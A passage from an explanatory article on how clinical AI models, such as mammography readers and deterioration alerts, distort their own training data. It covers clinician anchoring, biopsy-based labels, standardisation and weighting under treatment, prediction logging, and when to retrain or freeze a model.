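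Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it more often than those who answered first, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged compared with 65%. The difference was clearest around the AI's cut-off for showing a flag, a confidence of 60%. Those who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who answered first.

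Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. The AI was right about 94% of findings and the radiologists about 90%, so in many of these conflicts the radiologist probably kept a wrong answer. The two groups' final accuracy was nearly the same (91% and 90%), because seeing the output immediately helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Recording an opinion first is therefore worse for patients if the model is much better than its users. The study was too small to measure this harm, and it used unusually difficult images.

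Many hospitals already collect opinions that clinicians form before seeing the AI's output. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved imaging products work as second readers, so the radiologist reads the image first and the AI checks it afterwards. A hospital with such a product only needs to save the first reading before anyone edits it.

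Two radiologists often read every mammogram in breast screening. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, both radiologists read without the AI, and its results appeared only at the meeting where staff decided whom to recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's national programme, which also uses two independent readers and a consensus conference. But a second reading gives a label free of the model's influence only if that reader has not seen the AI's output.

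Replacing one of the readers with AI also removes a source of clean labels. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first opinions on 220 women, some from an AI and some from other radiologists. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This would put more corrections into the training data, but the final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI gave the first opinion, and every label came from someone who had seen an earlier opinion.

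### Labels that do not depend on the clinician

A biopsy result does not depend on whether the radiologist agreed with the AI. A tumour found at the next screening round can also show that everyone missed something at the previous one. These are the strongest labels for a diagnostic model, but they take time to arrive and cover cancers better than healthy patients. The third-reader study counted a woman as having cancer only if a laboratory confirmed it, and as healthy if further tests found nothing or nobody recommended any. If the radiologists and the AI all missed a woman's tumour, the study would therefore count her as healthy.

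To catch those errors, a hospital has to follow up patients everyone considered normal, or give a random sample of them an extra test. The sample need not be large, because the stable signal Hardt describes can be weak and still keep retraining on course. Suppose a random 10% of scans have a correct label from follow-up and clinicians copy the model's answer on the rest. If the developer trains on all the scans, each version keeps 90% of the previous version's error, so halving the error takes about seven updates. Training on the 10% alone would remove the error in one update if there were enough of those scans.

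Independent labels do not help when the model changes the outcome itself, as when an alert prevents a death.

### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

Prediction under intervention extends treatment-naive risk by estimating the risk under any stated treatment, such as "no statins for ten years". If it works, the estimate does not depend on how many patients the old model caused doctors to treat.

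Simple ways of getting that answer fail. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cardiovascular model from New Zealand that includes blood-pressure medication among its predictors. For one example patient, the model gives a five-year risk of 11% with medication and 8% without. The medication probably looks harmful because doctors prescribe it to people already at higher risk. Fitting the model only to untreated people would give about the same 8%. The review also cites a survey of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO. All of the studies included only patients who had received ECMO, though 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

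In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same age and vital signs, half have raised blood lactate, a marker of poor circulation. Without treatment, 50% of the patients with raised lactate and 10% of the others would die, or 30% overall. Treatment halves each risk, and doctors give it mostly to patients with raised lactate.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 400 patients, 100 deaths | 100 patients, 50 deaths |
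| Normal lactate | 100 patients, 5 deaths | 400 patients, 40 deaths |
| All | 500 patients, 105 deaths (21%) | 500 patients, 90 deaths (18%) |

A model that uses only age and vital signs predicts a risk of 19.5%. A model fitted to the untreated patients predicts 18%. A model with treatment as a predictor gives 21% with treatment and 18% without, so the treatment looks harmful. The true risks are 15% with treatment and 30% without.

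Standardisation recovers the 30% in two steps:

1. Among untreated patients, find the death rate at each lactate level. It is 50% for raised lactate and 10% for normal.
2. Average the two rates over all 1,000 patients, half of whom have a raised lactate. The result is 30%.

The weighting that can correct a monitored AUROC gives the same answer:

1. Find the chance that a patient at each lactate level goes untreated. It is 20% for raised lactate and 80% for normal.
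2. Count each untreated patient as 1 divided by that chance, which is 5 for raised lactate and 1.25 for normal.
3. The 100 untreated patients with raised lactate now count as 500 with 250 deaths, and the 400 others count as 500 with 50 deaths. The death rate is 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, write standardisation as

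μ₀(X\*) = E[ E[Y | X, A = 0] | X\* ],

where A = 0 means no treatment, X is everything the developer needs to adjust for, and X\* is the smaller set of features the finished model uses. In the example, X includes lactate and X\* does not. The hospital needs lactate results to train the model, but a doctor can use the model without them.

The developer also has to test the model against untreated risk. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, an ordinary model had a squared error of 2.9 on recorded outcomes, and a model weighted to predict untreated risk had an error of 5.5. Measured against what would have happened without treatment, the ordinary model's error was 3.6 and the weighted model's was 1.0. A developer who compared the models on recorded outcomes would have chosen the one that was worse at predicting untreated risk.

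The difference was smaller on real data. Boyer and colleagues used data on 4,149 Americans without heart disease to predict cardiovascular risk if nobody started statins. US guidelines recommend statins when that risk exceeds 7.5%, so a model that underestimates it leaves some people untreated. The ordinary model generally underestimated it. After adjustment for statin use, its squared error was 0.090, compared with 0.087 for the weighted model. Three ways of adjusting gave noticeably different errors for the same model, which suggests that at least one of them rested on a wrong assumption about who takes statins or who falls ill.

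### The factor nobody recorded

Both methods, like the use of untreated patients' charts, assume conditional exchangeability, so the lactate result has to be in the record. If doctors see it on a bedside device and nobody enters it, the developer can calculate only the 18% and cannot detect the mistake from the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives a decision-maker's assessment as another example of a factor that breaks this assumption.

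Assigning treatment at random removes the problem, because no hidden factor can then influence who is treated. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes a compromise in which the developer takes the treatment effect from trials and adds it to a prediction model built from ordinary records. But trials seldom include the oldest and sickest patients, so the effect may differ in the hospital's own population.

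Like weighting in monitoring, prediction under intervention needs data on untreated patients who are similar to the treated ones, so it works best where doctors follow the model loosely. In the earlier example of patients with a 0.40 risk, it would predict 0.40 without treatment and 0.20 with it in every period, so the advice would stop alternating. This would work only if doctors left a few of these patients untreated.

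Repeat assessments cause another difficulty. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, describe a man whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after he starts medication. If a model includes the known effect of the medication and also uses the new reading at his next visit, it counts the benefit twice. They solve this by continuing to use 140, the last value before treatment. On the records of 4 million people in the UK, this made the estimates consistent between visits with little change in how well they ranked patients.

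A more flexible version handles several treatments at once, including changes in diet or exercise that hospitals rarely record, by modelling their effects on risk factors such as blood pressure. The researchers have to draw a diagram in advance showing which factors affect which others, and any error in it carries over into the predictions. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system yet records enough data to support such methods.

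### Recording who saw what

Every approach so far requires knowing which patients the model influenced. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that stores this information. Each time a model runs, the system saves the prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the data the model used. A separate program later looks up the outcome, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, and attaches it to the saved prediction. The system can also record whether a clinician accepted an alert and show or hide output at random, which would create a holdout set automatically.

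To be useful for retraining, a log should also record the model version and whether anyone opened the screen that displayed the score. Without the version, a developer who pools several years of data cannot tell which records a faulty version affected.

A log also allows a comparison of patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If an alert appears only above the threshold, the two groups should be almost alike, except that doctors saw alerts for only one of them. If 10% of those just below die and 9% of those just above, the alert probably prevents about one death in ten near the threshold. This comparison estimates the effective intervention rate without withholding any alerts. The estimate doesn't cover patients far above the threshold, and reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would take more than 10,000 patients on each side.

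A log cannot record what the doctor would have done without the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make this point about recorded treatments in general, since the preceding score may have influenced a decision heavily or not at all. Corbin and colleagues tested their system on 12 models that predicted laboratory results, but only in silent mode, so the test did not show how completely the system records clinicians' responses.

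### When to leave the model alone

In Adam and colleagues' simulations, a frozen model did better than one that retrained on its own false alarms. But a frozen model slowly becomes outdated, so its developers have to decide how much accuracy it must lose before an update is worthwhile.

The holdout example shows roughly when to retrain. The best possible score would prevent 800 deaths among 100,000 patients. With 10,000 of them in the holdout set, the hospitals prevent 648. Using the old model for everyone is better as long as it prevents more than 648 deaths, so the hospitals should wait until it has lost about a fifth of its benefit. With only 4,000 patients in total, the best score would prevent 32 deaths and the holdout approach 8, so the hospital should wait until the old model has lost three quarters of its benefit. These thresholds assume that the developer trains only on the new holdout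 set. Adding older clean records would make an earlier update worthwhile.

Updating a model also disrupts how clinicians use it. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, point out that clinicians learn where a model tends to be right, and that a new version can be better on average but wrong in some of those places. To measure this, they take the patient pairs the old model ranked correctly and calculate the share that the new model also ranks correctly. If an update raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82, this share could in principle be as low as 78%. In their experiments on intensive-care records, a training method that rewarded agreement with the old model's correct rankings raised the share by about 2 percentage points without a significant loss of AUROC.

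Rewarding a new version of the model for repeating the old version's correct rankings can go wrong in a feedback loop, because the developer uses recorded outcomes to judge which rankings were correct. If false alarms led to deaths, those alarms count as correct, and the method rewards the new version for repeating them.

Leaving the model unchanged is usually best when the patients and treatments are stable, when the hospital is too small for a holdout set, or when withholding the score would be dangerous and the record does not show why doctors treat. If such a model has become too inaccurate to use, the hospital can withdraw it. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that the hospital could instead stop using it for treatment decisions and keep it for purposes such as care planning. A prediction that does not change treatment has much less effect on the next set of records.

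### Which approach suits which influence

Balcarcel and colleagues' lowest-ranked option is to build an ordinary model and hope that the feedback loop is small. They stress that no single remedy works everywhere. The table matches the approaches to the ways a model affects its own training data.

| The model's influence | Suitable approach | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians copy its reading of a scan | Save an opinion before the output appears, or use biopsy and follow-up | Someone also checks patients whom everyone called normal |
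| Alerts prevent an outcome that develops slowly | Holdout set, ideally across a region | Enough patients, and little harm from a missing score |
| Alerts prevent an outcome within hours | Prediction under intervention, with logged alerts and treatments | The record shows why doctors treated, and some similar patients went untreated |
| A poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold care | Trial data, or a holdout set where doctors still offer the treatment | Some similar patients receive the treatment |
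| The model decides who has a test | Test a random share of the patients it would skip | The test is safe enough to give without a medical reason |
| The model drafts the notes | Keep the draft and the final text | Clinicians correct the draft |

Several of these influences can occur together. A model that reads chest X-rays may shape the radiologist's report, affect who gets a CT scan and change how soon treatment starts. Saving the radiologist's opinion from before they saw the model's output would remove the first effect from the data but leave the other two.

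Withheld care is the hardest case. Under the rule that Balcarcel and colleagues describe, no transplant patient with a low score receives ECMO, so the hospital has no recent evidence of how such patients would do on it. Better logging cannot supply that evidence, and standardisation and weighting cannot estimate survival under a treatment nobody received. A holdout set would help only if doctors without the score still offered ECMO to some of these patients. If those doctors had also come to follow the rule, the hospital would need results from a trial or from a centre that still gives such patients ECMO.
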